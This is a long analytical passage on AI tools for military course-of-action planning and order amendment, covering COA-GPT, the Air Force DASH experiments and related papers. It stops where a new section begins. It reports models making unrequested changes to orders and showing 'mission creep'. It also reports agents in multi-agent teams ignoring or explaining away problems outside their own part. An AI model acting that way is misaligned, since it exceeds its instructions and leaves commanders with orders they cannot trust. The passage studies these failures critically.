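The software detects problems mostly by comparing incoming reports with the order, which it holds as a list of times, places and resources. It raises an alarm when a report differs from the list by more than a set amount. If that amount is too small, the alarm goes off all night and the division goes back to sending a new order every half hour.

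How often the software replans depends on what triggers it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compared several triggers in simulated tasks that a language model shared with a partner. One trigger interrupted the model only when the partner's behaviour contradicted the model's assumptions. The others made it replan every ten steps, whenever the partner finished something or picked up a relevant item, or whenever a second language model judged that it was time. These could achieve about the same reward, but they typically caused tens of replans per episode and sometimes more than a hundred, while the contradiction trigger mostly caused a low single-digit number. A division would want the contradiction trigger, because each time it replans, several headquarters have to redo their work.

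Reports arrive as speech, chat messages and typed text, so a language model is the natural tool for the second step. It reads "boats gone at South, road cratered, nothing before daylight" and fills in the database fields for site, status and expected reopening. It can also make mistakes, such as inventing a value for a field that no report mentioned or counting two messages about one artillery strike as two strikes.

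Some designs deliberately add estimated enemy positions to the picture. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a generative model that estimates where unseen enemy units are from the enemy's doctrine and the terrain. For example, artillery tends to sit behind high ground. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines. This distinction is useful, but it has to be carried over into the simulation that tests the options. If the simulation treats an estimated battery as an observed one, the staff may reject North because of guns that nobody has seen.

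Designers can generate options with language models, which are flexible, or with optimisation software, which is exact. Language models often do badly at solving complicated planning problems directly, so researchers at MIT have the model translate a plain-language description into a formal problem, which optimisation software then solves. Colonel Ryan Bell, who commands a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, told Breaking Defense in *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are not good at developing courses of action.

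*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) lists the drawbacks of exact methods. Someone has to write every precondition and effect by hand, the methods usually assume near-complete knowledge of the situation, and they handle unforeseen events poorly. In the paper's system, a language model makes the high-level plan and conventional software runs each robot.

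When the model and the solver work together, the weak point is the translation between them. Suppose the model describes the river problem to the solver but leaves out that both brigades now share one set of assault boats. The solver might then send the 2nd Brigade across at 0430 in boats that the 1st Brigade is still using. It would still certify the plan as optimal, because the plan is the best answer to the problem as the model described it.

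Ordinary software is well suited to checking a plan against its constraints. Simple rules can find two columns on one road at the same time, a unit without enough fuel to reach its objective, or a task that belongs to another headquarters. An optimisation program can also establish that no plan meets every requirement. For example, if the staff enters "jamming is on while boats are in the water" as a strict requirement, the 2nd Brigade has to finish crossing by 0420, but it does not get its boats until 0500. The program should report that there is no solution, so that a person can decide whether to drop the requirement or ask corps for more jamming. A language model given the same instructions may write a plan that breaks the requirement and not mention it.

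A simulation can test an option against an enemy. Yilmaz, Meyer zu Drewer and Moore, from the simulator company CAE and the UK's defence laboratory Dstl, have connected CAE's ground combat simulation to a language-model assistant that analyses courses of action. The results depend on what the simulation includes. If it doesn't model mud, for example, it won't show which options wet ground would slow down.

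A program can then rank the remaining options. Park and colleagues would rank them by probability of success, expected losses and the reliability of each estimate, and would show the commander how the program reached each figure. They leave the final decision to the commander, but the ranking still matters a good deal because a commander who has just woken up will probably pay the most attention to the first option.

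Drafting looks like the easiest step for a language model, but a mistake here can undo the work of all the other steps. The text may give 0400 as the time for handing over the boats when the chosen plan has 0500, or mark a paragraph "No change" when it should change. One remedy is a second program that converts the finished text back into fields and compares them with the approved plan.

Finally, the software uses rules to send each task to the unit that must carry it out and to record who has acknowledged it. A unit that missed FRAGORD 6 can misread FRAGORD 7, so the software should hold back or flag an order if the unit hasn't received the previous one. When the recipient is a drone, the software has to convert the task into a command in the drone's own format. A drone may follow impossible coordinates that a brigade would call back to question.

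### Changes nobody asked for

A language model asked to update an order normally writes the whole order again, one word at a time, rather than changing a single line as a person would. It therefore has to copy every line that should stay the same.

The model sometimes makes copying errors. Suppose an order holds 60 facts that should not change, and the model copies each one correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 60 are copied correctly is 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%. If the staff asks for seven amendments and the model rewrites the order each time, the chance drops to 0.999⁴²⁰, or about 66%. The 99.9% figure is invented, and a strong model may copy far more accurately, but errors accumulate because each rewrite starts from the last one.

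A bigger problem is that the model may "improve" parts of the plan it wasn't asked to change. It has learned to produce coherent text that people rate highly, and nothing in the old order marks which parts are open to revision. If asked to move the 2nd Brigade to North at 0500, it may also move the jamming to 0450, since a crossing without jamming looks like a mistake. The new order then reads better than FRAGORD 7 but is wrong, because corps controls the jamming and will stop it at 0420 regardless of the division's order. A tired reader is less likely to notice this error than a garbled place name, because the new time looks sensible.

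Newer models still have this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that "mission creep" is common. This is a commentator's judgment of general use rather than a measurement, but the model is one of the strongest available.

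Staffs can limit the damage from unintended changes by using a program that compares the old and new orders field by field and lists every difference. The operations officer then sees "jamming: 0350 became 0450" next to the expected changes. This works well on structured fields but badly on free text, where the program also lists sentences that were reworded without changing their meaning, and the reader starts to skim after twenty of these.

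Locking is a stricter method, in which the software stores the order as fields and lets the model write only to some of them. In the strictest version, the model only produces a list of changes, such as "task 10, place: North", and an ordinary program applies them to the stored text and copies everything else exactly. This format suits a fragmentary order, which also lists changes to an existing order.

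The river table already has sensible locks. The model may propose changes to the division's own eight tasks, but it may only draft a request to change the other four. The commander's intent should be locked too.

Neither method detects when a needed change is missing. When the jamming is locked, the list of differences shows nothing wrong, and only the constraint check reveals that the 2nd Brigade has lost its protection.

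### COA-GPT

The United States has worked on automated planning for decades. In the Gulf War of 1991, planners scheduled transport with the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART. Around 2000 the Army was developing CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an Army planning aid from those years and compares it with human planners in a trial modelled on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's work from a person's. In 2008 the defence research agency DARPA began Deep Green, meant to simulate possible futures during a battle so that a commander would have options ready. Later researchers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs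 and colleagues, 2024) reports considerable interest in using it to assign aircraft and weapons to targets, partly because the simulated setting is fairly simple.

Language models removed the need for most of that training and hand-coding. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army's research laboratory, used two commercial models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and a version of GPT-4 that could read images. It supplied all the military information in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The prompt describes the model as a commander's assistant, lists the commands it may give, and includes a passage of doctrine short enough to fit on an index card. The passage names six forms of manoeuvre (envelopment, flank attack, frontal attack, infiltration, penetration and turning movement), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones.

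The user adds the mission, a written description of the terrain, and a list of every unit on both sides with its type and coordinates. The image-reading version also gets a satellite picture with the units drawn on it. Within seconds the model returns a plan with a name, a summary of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. Each command is either to move to a point and fight any enemy on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit.

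The model is also prompted to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable, which are the tests a staff applies in the Army's quick planning method. The same model writes both the plan and the explanation, and no separate program checks its work. A ten-line program could catch two errors in the prompt's own sample plan, which uses a command that is not on the permitted list and gives an aviation unit an order with a mechanised infantry unit's identification number.

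A commander revises the plan by typing a comment, and the model writes a complete new plan in reply. In the experiment, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments every time. They used the first to order both aviation units to attack the enemy's aviation. They used the second to send the scouts alone to one bridge and split the other ground forces into two groups, each heading for one of the enemy's artillery units.

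The test scenario, Operation TigerClaw, is also a river crossing. Sixteen friendly units have to cross by several bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The scenario runs in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, with the game's siege tanks representing M1A2 tanks. A side earns 10 points for each unit that crosses a bridge and each enemy unit it destroys, and loses 10 for each unit that retreats across a bridge and each unit it loses.

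Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with two kinds of reinforcement-learning program and with a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with mouse and keyboard. For each version of COA-GPT, they generated five plans and ran each one ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan give nearly the same result, and the 50 runs are closer to five independent trials.

Even without comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than all the earlier programs. The version with a map image merely matched them at first, but scored higher after one comment. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% below the human expert's average, although the expert's scores varied more. COA-GPT needed no training in simulated battles, while the strongest earlier program needed 112,000 of them and would need more if the forces or terrain changed.

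COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods did, while destroying about as many of the enemy's. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because the experiment let COA-GPT give each unit only one command at the start, which the unit followed until the battle ended, whereas the other programs and the human expert could give new commands throughout. The expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most enemy units. Skill probably explains part of that, but the pattern is what one would expect if changing a plan during the fight saves lives.

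The best-known simulation of machine-made courses of action tests first plans. A commander's comments change the plan before the battle begins, and no bridge is lost during the fighting. According to the paper's abstract, COA-GPT can update plans during missions. The software could issue a second plan, but the experiment doesn't include one. It also has no order already in force, no neighbouring headquarters with its own schedule, and nobody who has to turn a column of vehicles around.

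The experiment is also a limited test of validity, meaning whether a plan could be carried out and makes tactical sense. Goecks and Waytowich call their plans valid, but they measured a game score. The enemy holds fixed positions at the crossings, with one aviation unit on a fixed patrol, and the model receives a list of units that includes every enemy location. The listed scoring rules give no points for seizing the objective, which was the mission.

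Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, uses COA-GPT as a case study and warns against this kind of reliance on numbers. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, cites the American body counts in Vietnam, which units inflated to please their superiors and which only 2% of American commanders considered an effective measure of success. Gallitelli also cites the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's point that an enemy reacts, so nobody can predict the effect of an action with certainty. The StarCraft enemy barely reacts. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge this and list a more realistic opponent as future work.

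The result still has some value. A general-purpose model given only a very short summary of doctrine came close to a human expert in a setting it had not been trained for, and today's models are far stronger than GPT-4.

The Army has kept developing the system. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes bringing COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. Leaders at several levels of command can now direct the software by drawing on a shared map. Amar Marathe, the programme manager, describes communicating intent to machines across a scattered team as a major scientific hurdle. An arrow on a map leaves less room for misunderstanding than a paragraph. Researchers can also swap in new AI components without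 rebuilding the rest of the system. The announcement, published during the exercise, gives no results. The laboratory promises to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, and lists further work on how the software changes what planning staffs do.

### Later systems and changes in mid-operation

In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, a paper in Dakota State University's collection, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) describe adapting Palantir's commercial AIP platform to develop courses of action for a battalion. They further trained a model on manuals and other military documents, then tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs and, most notably, could not work properly with graphics, a serious problem because military planners rely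 on maps. Schroder and colleagues advise caution about using such tools in planning.

Inconsistency is a particular nuisance when revising an existing plan. If the software answers the same question with one plan at 0200 and a different one at 0205, the staff cannot tell whether the difference is due to the new report or to chance.

Park and colleagues, at South Korea's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University, try to avoid this in their 2026 architecture by using a different tool for each stage of planning. Basic analysis of the area uses rules, because the facts change slowly. A language model reads the higher headquarters' order and extracts the stated and implied tasks. AI then generates many courses of action, and a wargame tests them against the enemy's most likely plan. Park and colleagues want the greatest precision at the reading stage, because a misread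 mission undermines every later stage. They have not yet built or validated the system, and they focus on planning before an operation, leaving the automation of execution for later. Chinese researchers Zou, Ding and colleagues take a similar approach in *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, which proposes a system called COA-LLM for coordinating swarms across domains.

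The military work closest to drafting a fragmentary order addresses the narrower question of which units should get a new plan. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, summarise a method from Hong and colleagues for handling unexpected events in combat. A language model receives the state of each unit, the importance and urgency of each task and a description of what has happened, then picks the units and tasks to replan. At the river, it should pick the 2nd Brigade, the engineers and the 1st Brigade's boats, and leave the 3rd Brigade alone. This keeps the change small before planning starts, but if the model leaves out an affected unit, the planner never considers it.

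Factory and transport scheduling has a rule-based version of the same idea. After a breakdown, *ALAS* (2025), a system of several language-model agents, repairs the plan locally, for instance by reordering the queue at one machine.

Simulations of robot teams have begun to include changes in the middle of a mission only fairly recently. In 2025, Zhu, Chen and colleagues complained in *DEXTER-LLM* that language-model planners mostly produced a single plan for a known environment and could not adapt during operation. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) tests that kind of adaptation, using software that combines a language model with temporal logic, a formal way of stating what must happen before, after or during something else. In one run of a simulated rescue at a chemical plant, a drone looked for a metal mesh to use on a fire.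 When it failed to find one within two minutes, the system changed to a plan that used water. In another run, the plan was to smother an electrical fire with soil, but the drone came across a mesh on the way, and the language model revised the plan to use it.

Those are real changes to a plan in progress, and temporal logic could express the rule about jamming and boats. But the robots obey at once, have no subordinates to brief, and face a fire rather than an enemy that can watch them and move its reserves in response. None of the combat simulations described here combines an order already in force, a disruption and a machine-written amendment that reaches units halfway through their tasks. So far, only theory and arithmetic like the two-thirds rule address whether fast amendments help units in that situation.

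### How often current models guess

GPT-4 is a poor guide to the models a staff would use now, so newer evidence on reliability matters more than the StarCraft scores. One relevant habit is guessing. The benchmarking firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks models factual questions on business, law, health, science, the humanities and software, and calculates

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

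This rate is the share of the model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know. It is easily confused with the share of all answers that are wrong, which is much lower. If a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 60%, it gives wrong answers to 15 of the remaining 25 questions. For the other 10, it admits that it does not know or answers only in part.

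In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The lowest rates on the benchmark are about 4%, for two Gemini 4 models. The third lowest is 8%, for a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, so a low rate does not show that a model knows much.

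Progress has been uneven. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol at 92% and its successor GPT-6 Astra at 51% in September, and the next Astra scored higher again. The firm replaced some of the questions in October, so the September figures are only roughly comparable with later ones. The gap between 4% and 59% is too large for the new questions to explain, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

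The benchmark has no military questions and does not ask models to write orders. It also tests memory, whereas drafting software should take its facts from the division's reports. But both raise the question of what a model does when it lacks a fact. If nobody has reported how much weight the bank at North will bear, a model that tends to guess may write a plausible figure, and the engineers may build to it. A rule can reduce this risk by rejecting any number in the draft that is not linked to a report or the old order.

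### Several agents, and nobody in charge of the whole

Designers increasingly split the staff's work among several AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on their own. Small Wars Journal describes a set of these agents on Palantir's Vantage platform. One agent acted as executive officer and combined the others' work into a mission statement and a timeline. Another turned the results into briefing slides without access to the original scenario, so it could not have noticed if an earlier agent had written 0500 instead of 0400.

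Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared teams like this with one agent working alone, using non-military tasks. In one experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The researchers gave the job either to a single agent or to a manager with eight coders, all running on the same model.

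The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so users can't tell how a team of agents will behave by testing one of those agents alone.

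Diffusion of responsibility explained much of this. Each agent kept to its own module, fewer tested the finished program, and those that saw a problem outside their part were more likely to ignore it or explain it away. A staff can fail in the same way. An artillery agent can correctly report that its timings still hold, and a movement agent that the road to North is clear, yet the 2nd Brigade still crosses without jamming because no agent was responsible for comparing the two reports.

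Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat and several forms of review, including reviewers told to look for safety problems in the whole system, but most of these left the gap open. Adding a second agent to criticise the first may therefore not be enough to make machine-written orders safe. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down what the whole system had to achieve before dividing up the work, and one agent was responsible for making sure it did and was allowed to change any part. For FRAGORD 7, the written list would include jamming over every boat crossing, and the agent responsible for it would need to read all five paragraphs. It could not extend the jamming itself, but it could tell the operations officer at 0205 that the 2nd Brigade was about to cross without any.

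## Air Force experiments comparing software with staff officers

The US Air Force has compared planning software with trained people in a series of two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). It ran three in 2025 and two between May and July 2026. In the most striking result, 97% of the best program's courses of action were valid, compared with 48% of those produced by people.

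Most of these people were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and some were enlisted airmen. Their job is closer to amending an order during an operation than to the Army's two-day planning process, because new tasks arrive while earlier ones are still under way.

### The Transformational Model

The experiments rest on the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which is a list of decisions rather than an AI model. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) traces it to 2022, when Colonel Jonathan Zall began dividing command and control into what are now 52 subfunctions. Each describes one decision someone makes during an operation and the information they need to make it. Thirteen belong to battle management, and each provides input to the next. The 2025 sprints tested three of the 13,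 one at a time.

| Subfunction | Question | At the river | Sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive actionable entity | What could and should we do about this object or unit? | Strike, jam or avoid the artillery that hit South | DASH-1 |
| Match effectors | Which weapon or system suits that action best? | Rockets, guns or aircraft | DASH-2 |
| Generate battle courses of action | What else has to happen for it to work? | Find the guns, clear the airspace, strike, bring the aircraft home | DASH-3 |

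Generating courses of action is therefore one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can execute. None of the three steps produces the text of an order.

Each sprint follows much the same pattern, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025). Battle managers first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then write programs to help with the chosen decision, test them in practice runs and take advice from the battle managers beside them. Finally, the battle managers work through a similar scenario with the new tools. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosts the sprints, said the aim was to show that the process had improved, not that one company's product was better than another's.

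This is a sensible way to develop software, but it weakens the comparison. Participants always work without the tools first and with them later, after days of practice on similar problems. The Air Force has described no control group that ran both scenarios unaided, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

### DASH-1: what to do about a target

In April 2025, four companies and a team of military programmers wrote tools for US and Canadian battle managers. The software had to recommend possible, permissible and desirable actions for problems ranging from striking an enemy target to refuelling friendly aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

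An official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time when people used the tools. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the experiments at the time, said the software's errors were "on par with human error".

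If Cannon meant the error rate, the software also produced three times as many wrong answers. For example, if people propose ten actions and eight are valid, software with the same error rate that finds 24 valid actions also proposes six invalid ones, which somebody has to pick out.

### DASH-2: choosing a weapon

The July 2025 sprint made that problem much larger. Six companies and one military team built software that took a request to attack a target and returned a ranked list of weapons and systems for the job. DefenseScoop, which watched part of the event, reported in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the choices included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools.

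In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that runs the sprints, said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour.

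The published figures are hard to reconcile. A drop from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold improvement, but Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Ohlund also said they produced 30 times as many solutions, but ten options is only about three times as many as three. One of the battle managers put the unaided time at about ten minutes. The officials may have been describing different programs or different runs. The software was clearly much faster, but none of the ratios from this sprint is very reliable.

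The official finding was that the software was about as accurate as the people. Claude, however, said that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target in cloudy weather. Both accounts can be true, since some of the human options were not viable either.

Still, software and people can make different kinds of errors even when their error rates are equal. Finney told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not given the programs any weather data. The missing data partly excuses the software, but a person would have considered the weather without being told to. A program without weather data can make the same mistake in every option that uses an infrared weapon. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and changing one algorithm would have raised this to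 more than 90%, so a single fault accounted for about two-thirds of the bad recommendations. Such a fault is easy to fix once somebody has found it, but until then it can invalidate a large part of the list.

Dividing 6,000 solutions by 20 problems gives 300 options for each problem. If an officer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes

300 × 30 seconds = 9,000 seconds = 2½ hours

At the river, an officer who started reading at 0200 would finish at 0430, half an hour after the boats were due to leave. Reviewing the full hour's output for all 20 problems would take 50 hours. If 70% of the 300 options were valid, about 90 would be bad. A human team that produced three options with the same error rate would have about one bad option, and an officer could read all three in 90 seconds.

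The software ranks the 300 options because nobody would read them all. An officer who reads only the top three needs 90 seconds, but the quality of the ranking then matters far more than the length of the list. The Air Force has not published how often the top-ranked option was valid. If each of the top three had an independent 70% chance of being valid, all three would be invalid only 2.7% of the time. The risk is much higher if they share a fault, such as all using infrared weapons under the same cloud. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make a shared fault harder to catch.

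A long list can still help, because it may include an option the officer would never have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when something needed investigating, the obvious choice was a reconnaissance aircraft, but a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to make full use of other services' systems. Five different kinds of option would probably serve this purpose better than 300 that differ only in detail.

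### DASH-3: building a course of action

The task became harder in September 2025. The Air Force's request for proposals, reproduced by BidNet Direct, asked for software that starts with a chosen weapon and target, works out what other actions must support the attack, and plans where every participant ends up afterwards. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that can approach from several directions. Each route has its own risks and needs its own refuelling, surveillance, cyber support and suppression of air defences.

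Six companies and a military team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action were "viable and tactically valid". The programs took under a minute, and the best reached 97%.

The comparison is between the best program and what appears to be the human average. The Air Force has not published an average for the programs or a score for the best human crew. When several programs compete, one usually does well partly by luck, and a buyer who picked another might get much less than 97%.

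Ohlund was frank about other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

- The problems were deliberately unfamiliar. The operators knew air operations but had one hour to solve problems that also involved other domains, and one of them, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare.
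- The real data are classified, so the experiment used unclassified approximations. This let companies take part quickly, but the operators had to work without the networks and performance figures they knew.
- The organisers put the operators under stress on purpose. People and programs received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, and the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it.
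- The company behind the 97% score had prepared the data heavily, standardising every spreadsheet and translating the written passages into a form its program could use.

Some of these caveats count against the software more than others. Stress and unfamiliar equipment are normal in war, and a program that remembers every jammer's range would be valuable to a tired staff at 0200. But a real headquarters has specialists, so a division that needs to know about jamming can ask an electronic warfare officer instead of relying on someone who read the briefing an hour ago. The 48% is therefore the score of generalists working outside their field, and a full staff would probably score higher.

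The data preparation is the most serious caveat when applying the experiment to fragmentary orders. An army can standardise its tables of missile ranges months in advance, but it cannot standardise a report that South has lost its boats before the loss happens. The experiment tested how well one program planned from clean data, so it is unclear how well the program would have planned from a garbled radio message.

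The sprint also did not settle the weather problem from DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added it by hand, Henley reports, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Finney said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that weather was a key focus, but Ohlund said it was not a primary one. Ohlund also said that the organisers saw no hallucinations, which is encouraging, although the Air Force has not described how they looked for them.

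The time comparison also leaves out the work of judging the program's plans. A person who spends 19 minutes building a plan judges its parts along the way, but an officer still has to judge a plan that a program produces in a minute. If the officer spends 30 seconds on each of ten options, the total is six minutes, which still saves 13. Under the one-third rule, a company would get about six of those 13 minutes.

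Some participants came to like the tools. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. But Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

### How many problems were revisions

Most of the problems that officials have described called for a new plan, such as an airstrike or a search for the source of a strange electromagnetic signal. At least one required planners to revise an existing plan by rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, a problem comparable to losing South. Such aircraft already have missions, fuel loads and places in a schedule, and the base that takes them in has its own aircraft to park and refuel. Airfield closures that the organisers announced during the scenario may have forced other revisions. Protecting a drifting Navy ship was a new task,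 but it may have required forces already committed elsewhere.

The Air Force has not published separate results for these problems. A program might do very well at planning airstrikes and badly at moving displaced aircraft, and the overall 97% would not show the difference. The scoring also seems to have left out plan stability. If a program rescued ten stranded aircraft by reassigning 60 others, judges could call the result valid even though 60 crews needed new orders.

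The sprints also did not score how units carried out a change, because no squadron had to receive a fragmentary order, work out what was different and brief its crews again. The results can therefore show that a headquarters produces options faster, but not that the force under it adapts sooner.

### When an order has ten parts

A 97% validity rate sounds close to perfect, but an order usually contains many decisions. Suppose that software assembles an order from ten independent parts, each 97% likely to be valid. The chance that all ten are valid is

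0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about one order in four would contain at least one bad part. To make the whole order valid 97% of the time, each part would have to be valid about 99.7% of the time.

Multiplying the parts' scores assumes that the parts fail independently. If one missing fact tends to spoil several parts together, more of the orders will be entirely sound than this calculation predicts, but the bad ones will go wrong in several places. The calculation can also overestimate the share of sound orders, because ten parts that are each valid can still conflict, as the jamming and the 2nd Brigade's crossing did.

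The same calculation with the human score gives 0.48¹⁰, or about one sound order in 1,500. Staffs plainly do better than this, presumably because they know their own work better than the DASH-3 operators knew theirs and because they catch many mistakes before an order goes out. A raw validity rate is therefore a poor guide to the quality of finished orders, whether people or software wrote them. The number of mistakes that remain after checking matters more, but the Air Force has published no figure for it.

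### The 2026 sprints

The Air Force combined the steps in its next experiment, a Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint (MASH) in May 2026. Software recommended an action, matched a weapon to it and built a course of action around the match. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each simulation used three programs from different teams, with software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passing data between them. Space Force members worked beside the airmen.

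Joining programs in this way lets the Air Force replace a weak one without rebuilding the rest. It also lets errors pass from one program to the next, so the last program could plan a faultless attack on something the first should not have picked. If each of the three steps were independently right 90% of the time, the whole chain would be right about 73% of the time.

In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia said his team used the software to complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. This is one officer's account after a week of practice, but it covers people and software working together. The gain is close to the sevenfold improvement in DASH-1 and far below the 120-fold gap between software and people in DASH-2, which describes how fast a program produces options. A headquarters whose staff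 still read those options and choose between them should expect a speedup closer to five- or sevenfold.

Ohlund also pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber action, and can only prepare options for a commander who does. The division at the river likewise lacks the authority to order four of its twelve tasks. Faster software would get the request for more jamming to corps sooner, but it would not shorten the time corps takes to answer.

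Another DASH followed in July, with a member of the Space Force leading the crew. The organisers asked companies and military teams to build tools that quickly recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). Henley also reports that the scenario included logistics and rules of engagement that changed while the operators worked. This is a good test of revision, because a rule change can forbid a sound plan even when no forces have moved.

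The organisers' software measured each trial and showed the results to operators and companies at once, but the official account gives no figures. Ohlund said in June that analysis of MASH was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. The Air Force has not published a validity score for either event. *Could Microservices Help the Space Force Make Faster, Better Quality Decisions?* (Host, 2026) reported plans for another sprint in the autumn, but no results from it have appeared.

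### What the Air Force has not published

Before DASH-2, the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) described the organisers' plan to measure how many decisions the teams recognised or missed, how quickly and accurately they decided, and how much the operators trusted the answers. The public results cover speed well but give little detail on accuracy. On missed decisions, they include only the DASH-1 figure for problems answered, and on trust, only a few quotations.

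The Air Force has not said how many courses of action the judges scored to produce the 97% and 48% figures in DASH-3, who the judges were, or whether they knew which plans came from software. It has not explained what made a plan "viable and tactically valid" either. A judge might fail one plan for a small timing error and another because it would have lost the aircraft. If people produced 25 plans and 12 were valid, they would score 48%, but with so few plans their true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 66%. Even 66% is well below 97%, so the best program probably did outperform these operators on these problems, though the size of its lead is much less certain.

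*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) gave ten questions on air force doctrine to four Brazilian Air Force analysts and to a language model that could look up the manuals. This was a quiz and not a planning test, but the paper reports each person's score and time. Three analysts answered all ten questions correctly, in 23, 26 and 42 minutes. The fourth got eight right in 15 minutes, and the model got eight right in about seven minutes. A summary saying only that the model matched an analyst in less than half the time would be true, but it would omit that the other three analysts scored higher.

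## Reports from exercises and staff colleges

The Air Force timed single decisions in its sprints. In a US Army field exercise in April 2026, the staff of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade used language models to write whole orders, which the brigade's battalions then had to carry out. The brigade was fighting an opposing force known as Geronimo at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The fullest account is a Modern War Institute article by Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, three captains on the brigade staff.

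### Three orders in about 23 hours each

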